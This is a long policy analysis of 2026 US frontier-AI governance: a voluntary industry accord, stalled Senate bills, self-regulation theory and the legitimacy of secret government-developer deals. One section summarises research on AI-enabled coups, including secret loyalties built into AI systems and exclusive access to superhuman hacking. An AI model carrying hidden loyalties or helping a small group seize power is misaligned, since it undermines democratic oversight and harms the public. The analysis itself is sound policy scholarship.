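The voluntary agreements probably haven't stopped a federal AI safety law, because Congress was unlikely to pass one anyway. The Senate's main talks had already stalled when Trump and six companies signed the 2026 accord. Some of the 2023 pledges became legal duties, but the federal versions lasted about a year, while California's are still in force. The accord could have a larger effect in 2027, when Democrats who want regulation take control of Congress.

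### The Senate on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, while AI executives were meeting Trump at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

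A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent without a vote, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's. Warner probably didn't expect to succeed, because the bill was so new that it had no number. Senators often make such requests to put an opponent on record, and Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He had planned the request for 24 September, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, so he wasn't simply reacting to the accord.

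Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as he could. He said that if Congress got safety wrong, it might miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing for the largest stock market listings in history would "voluntarily regulate themselves" when they could maximise profits instead. In an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), he argued that Congress needed to act before something "horrifying" happened.

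Cruz said he shared the worries about safety but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the growing number of different state laws. He also warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint was fair for a bill Warner wanted to pass without a vote, but it applies at least as well to an accord that Zuckerberg had drafted within about a week.

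Some Republicans wanted to go further than Cruz. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued in *The Washington Post* that day that testing before release should be mandatory for national security reasons. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the pair's own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

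Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House lunch, promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and deliberate further, but he did not commit to a bill. He praised the companies' statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review. His response is the most direct evidence that a legislator can treat the accord as a substitute for a law, but it is fairly weak evidence, because Johnson might have opposed regulation even without the accord and given another reason.

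### Why the Senate talks had stalled

Cruz was already working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

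Reports in mid-September, apparently about the same bill, show how much there was to disagree about. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Trump's continued opposition to regulation made agreement harder still, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

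Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections. Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them that a committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

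The accord is therefore a poor explanation for the breakdown. Zuckerberg had proposed the idea only the week before, when the senators were already stuck. The June order is a more plausible suspect because it came earlier and dealt with the same subject, but members of Congress wrote more bills after it than before it. (The attack on Hugging Face in July probably did more to prompt them than the order did.)

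### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, and within weeks their candidates to lead the Senate were competing over AI. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan". Hickenlooper wanted support for independent evaluation, a select committee on AI, and perhaps a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen replied with a plan to require evaluation of the leading companies and make them liable for the risks they create.

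More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) noted in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. The question combined two subjects, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no view on testing models. Hickok and Rotenberg also criticised Schumer for holding much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023. Those meetings did not lead to a federal law on frontier models. Private bargaining by legislators thus had much the same drawbacks as private bargaining by officials and, unlike the officials' bargaining, produced no pledges.

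A new law is more likely than it was in September, but a filibuster or a veto from Trump could still stop it. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 supported the law, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Hawley might be one of the four, but eleven likely supporters are much harder to identify.

No frontier safety bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will also lose his committee chair to a Democrat. The committee's senior Democrat has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

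### The other federal bills

The pending bills differ most in what the government could do after learning that a model was dangerous. Hawley's 2025 bill, among the strictest, would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and would bar anyone from releasing such a model without taking part. The penalty would be $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

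Other bills rely more on disclosure. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes one that would require developers to report serious failures and security breaches to the federal government. A much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, would require safety reports before the release of new frontier models and audits by organisations licensed by CAISI. Violations would cost $1 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also write CAISI into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it.

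Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft two days after Trump signed the June order. They can't have written it in response, because *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Trahan's office, is 269 pages long and has a time stamp from the morning of the signing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours.

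State laws are a main reason Congress finds it hard to agree. Cruz and the administration want a federal law partly to replace them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). A weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws could leave the public with less protection than no federal law.

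### How firms can head off a law

Economists have studied companies that regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model this as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, they and the firms compete to influence how strict the law is.

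Citizens organise only if they expect a law to improve on what firms already do by enough to justify a campaign. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily improving their conduct just enough that it is no longer worthwhile. This can benefit both sides, because firms avoid a stricter law and citizens get much of what they wanted without a political fight.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett looked for evidence in state data on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals around 1990. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily citizens could organise. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as one would expect if firms were responding to the threat of regulation. But people in those states may also have been more demanding customers or neighbours, so the threat of a law might not explain the whole difference.

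That study supports the theory's claim that a threat makes firms behave better, but it does not establish that better behaviour makes a law less likely. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz came closer to testing the second claim in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Their experiments found that modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less eager for strict public rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If people react to AI in the same way, the accord may reassure them less because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. However, opinions expressed in an experiment may not predict votes in Congress.

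The theory assumes that citizens can see how much firms have cleaned up before they decide whether to campaign, and this important assumption fits AI badly. A 1986 federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, so anyone could look up the figures. The accord gives the public no such figures. Citizens who can't see the audits may decide not to campaign because of a promise that the companies aren't keeping, and then it no longer follows that everyone gains.

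### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a law would cost firms 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so their expected cost is 40. They can make a pledge that costs 15 and cuts the chance of the law to 10%. This lowers their expected cost to 25, with 15 for the pledge and 10 for the law, so they make the pledge. If each unit firms spend provides one unit of protection, the public's expected protection also falls from 40 to 25.

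Now suppose the law had only a 10% chance of passing to begin with, and the pledge cuts this to 5%. The pledge then doubles the protection the public can expect, from 10 units to 20, with 15 coming from the pledge and 5 from the law.

On these assumptions, the public loses only if the pledge cuts the chance of a law by more than 15 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was below 15% at the start. Much of the dispute over voluntary commitments is therefore about how likely a law was in the first place.

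In the second case, though, the firms expect to pay 20 with the pledge and only 10 without it, so avoiding a law can't be their reason for signing. They would need another reason, such as reassuring customers or pleasing a president who can restrict their exports. Or they may already have been doing most of what they promised, in which case the pledge costs them almost nothing.

That last possibility undermines the assumption that protection matches cost. If a pledge only commits firms to what they were already doing, it adds no protection, and in the second case the public's expected protection falls from 10 to 5. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which American manufacturers adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, is a precedent. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had reduced their pollution no faster than other firms, and attributed this to the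 lack of penalties. But the assumption can also be too pessimistic. Developers know their own systems, and might find a measure that costs 15 and provides 35 units of protection. In the first case, the public would get 45 instead of 40, and the firms would still save money.

The 2023 pledges look more like the case where a law was unlikely. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and neither party had a bill close to passing. Mitt Romney and four other senators made one of the more serious bipartisan attempts in December 2024, FedScoop reported, with a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The pledges could have been one reason Congress felt so little urgency, but it seems unlikely that they prevented a strong law.

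It is harder to tell whether the accord delays legislation or prepares the way for it. Its signatories had little to fear from Warner's bill, which one objection was enough to stop. They had more to fear from the next Congress, and they signed five weeks before it was elected. Whatever their motives, they can now tell a Democratic committee chair that they have auditors and safety teams. Trump could cite them too if he vetoed a bill. There is not yet a good way to estimate how much the accord has reduced the chance of a law in 2027 or 2028, but the reduction could easily be larger than the one from the 2023 pledges.

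### From pledges to binding rules

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, defended the White House meeting as a way of "getting the process started". He suggested that officials could find out which rules the industry thought it could accept, and that legislators could learn from them. On this view, voluntary commitments are a trial from which Congress can copy what works.

The 2023 pledges offer some support for this. Three months after the first companies signed, Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned parts of the pledges on testing, information sharing and security into duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their test results and how they protected the weights. California's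 SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed exactly a year before the accord, covers much of the same ground. So do the 2026 federal bills:

| 2023 pledge | October 2023 order | California's SB 53 | Example from a 2026 federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Report the results to the Commerce Department | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Give a government board access 45 days before release (Warner, September) |
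| Share information about risks | Report training plans to the department | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent (Warner, September) |
| Protect model weights | Report security measures to the department | Publish the company's approach to securing weights | Follow security controls set by the board (Warner, September) |
| Publish reports on new models | No public report | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish a report, with some redactions allowed (FRONTIER Act, July) |

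These measures did not take up the vaguer pledges in the same way. None of them puts a general duty on frontier developers to research bias or help cure cancer. The order mainly told officials to write guidance on watermarking, and California covered watermarking in a separate law. Legislators mostly took up the promises that someone could check, which suggests that precise pledges are more useful to them than ambitious ones.

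Similar wording doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws. The same researchers and officials had been recommending tests and incident reports for years, and might have written them into bills anyway. California provides better evidence. The legislature noted in SB 53's findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. It then required large developers to write and follow such frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had evidently seen that companies could manage the voluntary practice before making it compulsory. The frameworks came more from the companies' own policies and the promises made in Seoul in 2024 than from the White House pledges, but this was the process Tillis had in mind.

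### What the revocation removed

The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun requiring developers to submit reports under its October 2023 order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The government then no longer had a general requirement that the largest developers report test results and security details. It could still receive some of this information under the testing agreements, but only with a company's consent. It is hard to say how much safety the country lost, because the reports were confidential and no outsider knows what officials did with them. The voluntary parts of Biden's policy, the testing agreements and the pledges, lasted longer than the compulsory part. California's law, which came later, is more secure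 because a president can't repeal a state statute alone, although Congress could override it.

Warner's July bill would turn another executive policy, the voluntary early-access programme in the June order, into a legal requirement. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* explains that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The current voluntary window is up to 30 days.

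The bill has some of the same gaps as the order. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that a developer would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing, and that the bill doesn't explain how to settle disagreements over the results. A voluntary trial run can prepare the way for a law by helping Congress fill gaps like these, but only if legislators find out how it went. Officials have kept the framework and its results secret, so most members can't learn from them. In August, Warner and four other Democrats were still asking the administration how it judged a model's risk to national security (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

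### Audits moved from the bills to the accord

Companies have also adopted ideas from bills in their pledges. The draft Great American AI Act included outside audits in June, as did Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act in July. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, publish a redacted version of the report, and send it to federal officials and participating state attorneys general, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The companies then promised outside audits in the September accord, but it does not require auditors to be licensed or reports to be published, and it sets no penalty.

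The companies adopted a milder version of something Congress was considering, as the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation predicts. The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft's licensed audits had already drawn objections from the industry. But auditing is an obvious idea, and the companies may have come to it without Trahan. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027 to write the accord's steps into law, the companies' response will be better evidence of their intentions than anything they said at the signing.

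## Does government involvement make developers' decisions more legitimate, or only less visible?

It can do either. Government involvement makes a developer's decision more legitimate when officials bring knowledge or legal authority that the company lacks, and when the public at least knows what sort of thing they are keeping secret. The testing agreements bring a fair amount of knowledge but little authority. The early-access framework is the least open, because officials decided privately to keep its rules secret.

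### Why involve officials at all?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so when officials have no part in a decision, the company usually makes it alone. When a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he conceded, "No one. Honestly, no one." Voters elected the president and can punish his party at the next election. Customers and shareholders can punish Amodei, but someone harmed by a model they didn't buy can do little except sue.

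Rishi Sunak made a similar argument in October 2023, shortly before he launched Britain's institute, saying that companies should not mark their own homework and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a good reason to test models before legislating, but it is weaker now that testing has gone on for three years.

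Officials also know things that developers don't. The nuclear weapons experts who helped Anthropic build its classifier had spent their careers learning which questions are cause for concern. A company that doesn't intercept foreign communications would also struggle to confirm the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But by Anthropic's account, officials did not explain the threat when they demanded the model's withdrawal, so they overrode the company's judgement without giving it the information to improve that judgement.

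Secrecy does not rule out legitimacy. Some test results would help attackers if they were published. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that democratic governments routinely limit access to information, and not only in intelligence work. A tax office, for example, keeps individual returns private, and few people think less of its authority for that. On this view, the important question is how a democracy makes its rules about secrecy.

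### Do legislatures come too late?

The best-known academic defence of executive government comes from two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the aftermath of the September 11 attacks with the financial crisis of 2008. They took the idea that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a remote danger, because no powerful group is pressing them to. Once it begins, a body with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees can't manage events that change by the day. The executive therefore acts first, often by reading an old statute creatively, and Congress mostly adjusts what it has done.

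They thought officials' 2008 deals with banks and insurers fitted this account perfectly. The AI deals seem to fit it too. Neither party had made frontier safety a priority before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House had a draft order ready by May, while the Senate was still arguing in September.

The comparison fails because the executive asked Congress for power in 2001 and 2008, while the Trump administration does not appear to have asked Congress to authorise the early-access programme. Congress authorised military force a week after the September 11 attacks and passed the Patriot Act about five weeks after that. In 2008 it approved the bank rescue within about two weeks of the Treasury's request, although the House rejected the first version. In these cases legislators voted in time to change the terms, and Posner and Vermeule point out that the Bush administration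 got most of what it wanted in 2001 but by no means everything.

The need to act quickly is also only a temporary justification. It might justify telephoning Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, but it can't justify keeping a finished set of rules from the public for months.

### What would make a president believable?

Posner and Vermeule accept that presidents can abuse their power but expect politics to restrain them more than law does. In an interview with Stern (2011), Vermeule called modern presidents "slaves to opinion polls" who can take the public only where it is willing to go. The November 2026 elections offer some support for this view, since many voters cared about AI and the president's party lost both chambers. But voters cannot react to the National Security Agency's threshold, because they do not know about it.

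Posner (2020) later wrote in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* that the optimism in his book with Adrian Vermeule about government led by the president was "less sustainable" in the Trump era. He asked whether a country that could elect someone like Trump could tolerate a powerful presidency with weak institutional checks, though he doubted that the old checks could return.

An earlier article by the pair, *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2007), is more useful for judging the AI arrangements. It starts from the problem that an honest president and a dishonest one can make identical speeches. The public can't tell them apart, so it may refuse an honest president powers that it would like him to have. The honest president can solve this by doing something that would harm a dishonest one more. For example, before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt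 brought two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, into his cabinet. They would see the secret evidence and could object publicly if Roosevelt misused it.

No Democrat is known to have a comparable role in the AI programme. Trump did send one signal that counts under this theory by adopting testing despite the objections of some of his own allies. Posner and Vermeule also recommend making decisions more transparent. Publishing the framework would do officials little harm if they apply it fairly and much more if they favour friends, so refusing to publish it is a reason for some distrust. The reason is weak, because an honest president may also dislike losing control, which Posner and Vermeule consider the main sacrifice a president makes to be believed.

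### Authority the executive does not have

The critics' most basic argument is that an executive can give a company only the authority it has itself, just as a letting agent authorized to collect the rent can't sell the house. Congress has given no official a general power to approve AI models. When officials tell a developer that they are comfortable with a release, they are therefore giving an opinion, perhaps a very well-informed one, rather than a legal approval that other people have a duty to respect.

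Britain's institute avoids this confusion by refusing to certify models as safe. American officials have been less careful. In June, for example, one said that the most powerful models would have to go through the administration.

An election is a poor guide to what voters want on one technical subject, which weakens the defence that these agreements are legitimate because the president's authority comes from voters. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so if Trump's voters expressed any view about federal oversight of frontier models, they were probably against it. Trump kept that promise, and he may have been right to change course after Mythos, but he can't easily claim that the election settled the terms of a programme nobody had proposed.

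People in other countries have even less say, although they use the same models and hackers can use those models against them. That is a serious problem for any national decision about AI, including one by Congress, so it isn't a reason to prefer legislators to officials.

### How each party can cite the other

When many people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say that others had a part in it, and it becomes hard to blame or credit anyone for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

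When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, it could tell excluded customers that the government had asked for the limits, and officials could say that the company had agreed to them voluntarily. Both statements were accurate, but neither helped a small security firm that wanted the model. Google relied on unpublished government checks in its reply to British MPs about Gemini 2.5 Pro, with much the same effect.

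The law professor Jon Michaels described an earlier version of the problem in *All the President's Spies* (2008), a study of intelligence cooperation between American agencies and private companies after 2001. Many of the arrangements were informal, and Michaels compared them to handshake deals. Officials could obtain data without a court order, so no judge examined the request, and Congress could not easily oversee deals it didn't know about. Companies' reasons for helping included patriotism and the value of good relations with the government. Michaels accepted the cooperation but wanted the law to require companies to report it, so that officials could no longer use them to avoid oversight.

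Involving two parties can also make a decision more visible if they fall out. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former government lawyer, argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies can partly stand in for the public as a check on secret government work, because they see some of it and have their own interests. Anthropic's lawsuit, for example, made its emails with the Pentagon public, but this check works only when the company and the government disagree.

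### Deeks's two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) examines what happens when secretive agencies adopt AI. The outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security work, and the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. Faiza Patel (2025), who directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, wrote in her review that the book amply demonstrates this double problem.

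The difficulty of explaining a model's output makes the usual remedies for secrecy less effective. In an older secret programme, a committee with the right clearances could ask the analyst who chose a target why they chose it. If the analyst relied on a model's ranking, nobody may know exactly why the model ranked that target first. The committee could still ask what data the model received, how often it had been wrong and how long someone spent checking the ranking. Those answers would be valuable, but they wouldn't explain why the model ranked the target first.

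The government's dealings with developers split the knowledge needed to explain a model's errors between organisations. Anthropic understands Claude better than the military does, but it can't see the military's prompts. An investigator who questioned only one of them could miss the cause of an error.

Deeks's argument counts in favour of some government involvement. CAISI tests what models can do and how they fail, which gives officials a somewhat better view into the inner box. A government that bought models without testing them would know less, and the public would be no better informed.

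Officials can also do more to explain secret decisions. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, notes that giving public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. When officials can't publish their reasons, she argues, they can still write them down for a smaller audience with access to the secrets. An official who has to justify a decision to a sceptical colleague may notice that the justification is poor.

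The public record on AI is not encouraging, because it suggests that officials often decided first and worked out their reasons later, if at all. The Pentagon's memo against Anthropic is dated after Hegseth announced the result, and the White House has identified no separate legal justification for the early-access programme.

### What if officials have the best systems to themselves?

Secret cooperation between a government and a developer could also concentrate power in very few hands. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people's help, such as soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running. These people can refuse, and fear of their refusal deters plotters. AI systems that could do their work would remove much of that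 protection.

The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust. Or senior people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to systems that are far better than human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

Exclusive access is the concern most relevant to these arrangements. The early-access programme can restrict a model to its developer and a few officials for up to a month, and officials who wanted Mythos for federal agencies also opposed giving it to more companies. Neither case comes close to a coup, because a month is short, rival developers have similar models, and hacking ability alone does not let anyone govern a country. The concern would be more serious if one developer had far more capable models than its rivals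 and officials could extend the delay without telling anyone.

The same argument is also a reason for government involvement. Davidson and his co-authors worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and a company that nobody inspects could keep its best systems to itself. They recommend that governments increase oversight of leading developers and buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their systems with several groups.

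By that standard, the Pentagon's agreements with many developers are better than relying on one. But the suppliers are less of a check if the department requires all of them to accept the same "any lawful use" terms. The early-access programme mostly shares models within the executive branch and with partners that officials help to choose. Giving access to an office that answers to Congress would reduce the danger more than giving it to another agency under the president.

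### Thompson's test for a justified secret

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, also proposed a way to decide which secrets a democracy can accept. People need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they support would fail if carried out in full view. Thompson argues that officials may be justified in keeping a particular secret if the public and its representatives could openly consider whether to allow secrets of that kind. Unmarked police cars are an everyday example. Drivers don't know which cars they are, but they know that the police use them and can campaign against the practice.

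Thompson and Amy Gutmann had set out a more detailed version in a 1996 book, which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under their version, a government may keep the details of a policy secret but not the policy itself, and it must disclose that the details are secret. Citizens must also be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) calls a secret shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something and deep when the public has no idea. Outsiders must know that a secret exists before they can argue about it, ask a court to release it or vote against the officials who keep it. Pozen doubts that a democracy can meaningfully consent to deep secrets in advance, since people would be agreeing to things they could never find out about or influence.

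The main difficulty with Thompson's test is deciding how specific the open decision must be. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that when a legislature gives people a right to government information, the same law marks out what the state may withhold. On that view, Congress approved a great deal of AI secrecy in 1966, when the Freedom of Information Act exempted classified records and confidential business information. Nearly every secret in these arrangements would then pass, including many that no legislator in 1966 could have imagined. It seems more useful to ask whether someone with authority openly decided what to keep secret in the particular programme. The results differ a good deal:

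| Arrangement | Main secret | Did anyone openly decide to keep it? | Can the public review it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 accord | Auditors' findings | No; the text leaves publication to the companies | Only if a company publishes |
| CAISI testing | Terms and most results | Partly; officials announced the testing but not the terms | Occasionally |
| Classified threshold | The test and the cut-off | Yes, in the June order, though the president decided alone | No stated date |
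| Early-access framework | The rules themselves | No; officials withheld them after the order | Not so far |
| Defence contracts | Most of the terms | Partly; Congress voted to protect what companies submit | Partly, after five years |

The classified threshold is surprisingly open to debate. Anyone can read in the order that the test is classified, that it concerns hacking and that the NSA director makes the determination, so members of Congress could debate now whether that is wise. The threshold is much harder to review later, because under the usual classification rules it could stay secret for 25 years or more, by which time the models will be long obsolete.

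The framework fails the standard even though its contents are probably much less sensitive. The order required agencies to write it but did not state that the public would never see it. The framework contains the programme's rules, which should be public under Gutmann and Thompson's version of the standard, even if the details of particular tests are not.

CAISI's testing came closer to passing before June 2026. Officials had announced the agreements, the public knew that testers withheld most of the results, and a few reports appeared. Officials then paused the reports on models. The pause might have been sensible, but they did not announce the decision to disclose less, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

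Only some of the secrecy in defence contracts is legitimate. Congress voted publicly to let the Pentagon protect companies' technical and business plans, and most people would accept that the military can't publish how it uses a system in battle. But whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans is a policy question, and when officials settle it in an unpublished clause, voters lose the chance to object to the policy. OpenAI helped by publishing part of its contract, because people could then at least argue about that wording, as some of its own staff did.

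Thompson's account of government secrecy is hard to apply to the accord because companies can normally keep their audits private. Outsiders can see from the text that the auditors report to the board, so the secret is shallow. But nobody has publicly explained why the public should not see even a summary. If the White House presents the audits as protection for the public, it is fair to ask for that explanation.

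Sagar's strong objection to the whole approach is that the executive, which holds the secret information, also judges how much it can safely disclose about its reasons for secrecy. Officials can give vague reasons or say that giving any would be dangerous. He compares asking them to assess the harm from disclosure to asking a suspect to supply the evidence. One of his examples is the total budget of the American intelligence agencies, which officials had refused for decades to publish regularly.

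That example turned out better than he expected. In 2007 Congress required officials to publish the total every year, and they have done so since without obvious harm. At first, officials may be the only people who can estimate the harm disclosure would do, but a legislature can overrule them. This suggests Thompson's test works best when someone outside the executive can enforce it.

### The telephone companies' secret help after 2001

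After the September 11 attacks, companies secretly helped American officials conduct surveillance, and Congress voted on it only later. There was a precedent. Sanchez recounts in *Minding your business* that from the 1940s to the 1970s, the main telegraph companies gave the government copies of cables entering and leaving the country, in an illegal project called Operation Shamrock. Senate investigators exposed it in 1975. Three years later, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve national security wiretaps inside the United States and made it a crime to wiretap without legal authority.

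In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass that court. The agency intercepted international calls and emails without warrants when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. It also collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. Much of the traffic passed through private networks, so the NSA needed the telephone companies' help.

The companies received regular letters assuring them that the president had authorised the programme. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, all but one of the letters added that the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception covered a period in 2004 when senior Justice Department officials had refused to approve the programme, and relied on the president's own counsel instead. Companies could apparently refuse, since Qwest reportedly declined to hand over customers' call records without a court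 order.

A few leaders in Congress knew about the programme. A briefing in 2003 left Senator Jay Rockefeller so uneasy that he wrote to Vice President Cheney. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not discuss the matter with his staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected, but the programme continued.

*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. The Justice Department argued that the president's constitutional powers and Congress's 2001 authorization of military force made the wiretapping lawful. A group of constitutional scholars and former officials disputed this in a January 2006 letter to Congress, though they noted that secrecy kept them from knowing all the details. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then came forward with documents about a secret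 room in the company's San Francisco building.

Customers sued the companies in about 40 cases. Lee writes in *The Legality of the NSA Wiretapping Program* that the early rulings went fairly badly for the government. One district judge held the wiretapping unconstitutional, and another rejected the government's claim that state secrets barred a case. In January 2007 the administration agreed to put the programme under the FISA court. Lee expected this to end the suits that sought only to stop the wiretapping. Claims for damages remained, and with millions of customers the bill could have been enormous.

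### What Congress did in 2008

Congress passed a temporary surveillance law in August 2007 and then argued for months about a permanent one. In June 2008, Lederman (2008) wrote in *What the FISA Debate is Not About* that some surveillance orders would begin to expire in August and that Congress still had not agreed on a replacement. The Senate approved the FISA Amendments Act in July by 69 votes to 28, according to a student law review note by Ratner. It had first rejected, by 66 votes to 32, an amendment to remove the bill's immunity for telecommunications companies.

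Under the act, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance that the programme was authorised and lawful. The judge could check whether enough evidence supported the certificate, but the company did not have to show that the assurance was correct. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009 and an appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2011, so the courts never gave a final ruling on whether the companies had broken the law.

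Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might refuse to help next time if they faced ruinous liability. This was reasonable, since a telephone company's lawyer is in a poor position to overrule the attorney general about a classified programme. Still, this is the clearest example of each party citing the other. The companies pointed to the officials' letters, the officials claimed the details were state secrets, and customers never got a final answer from either.

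### When does a later vote make a secret programme legitimate?

The 2008 vote did add some legitimacy. The new law's text was public, a court supervised the surveillance, and the main powers had an expiry date. Voters could look up how each senator had voted, including Barack Obama, who supported the bill after his presidential campaign had promised to oppose immunity. The act also ordered a review by the agencies' inspectors general, who criticised the administration in 2009 for relying on a single Justice Department lawyer for its early legal opinions.

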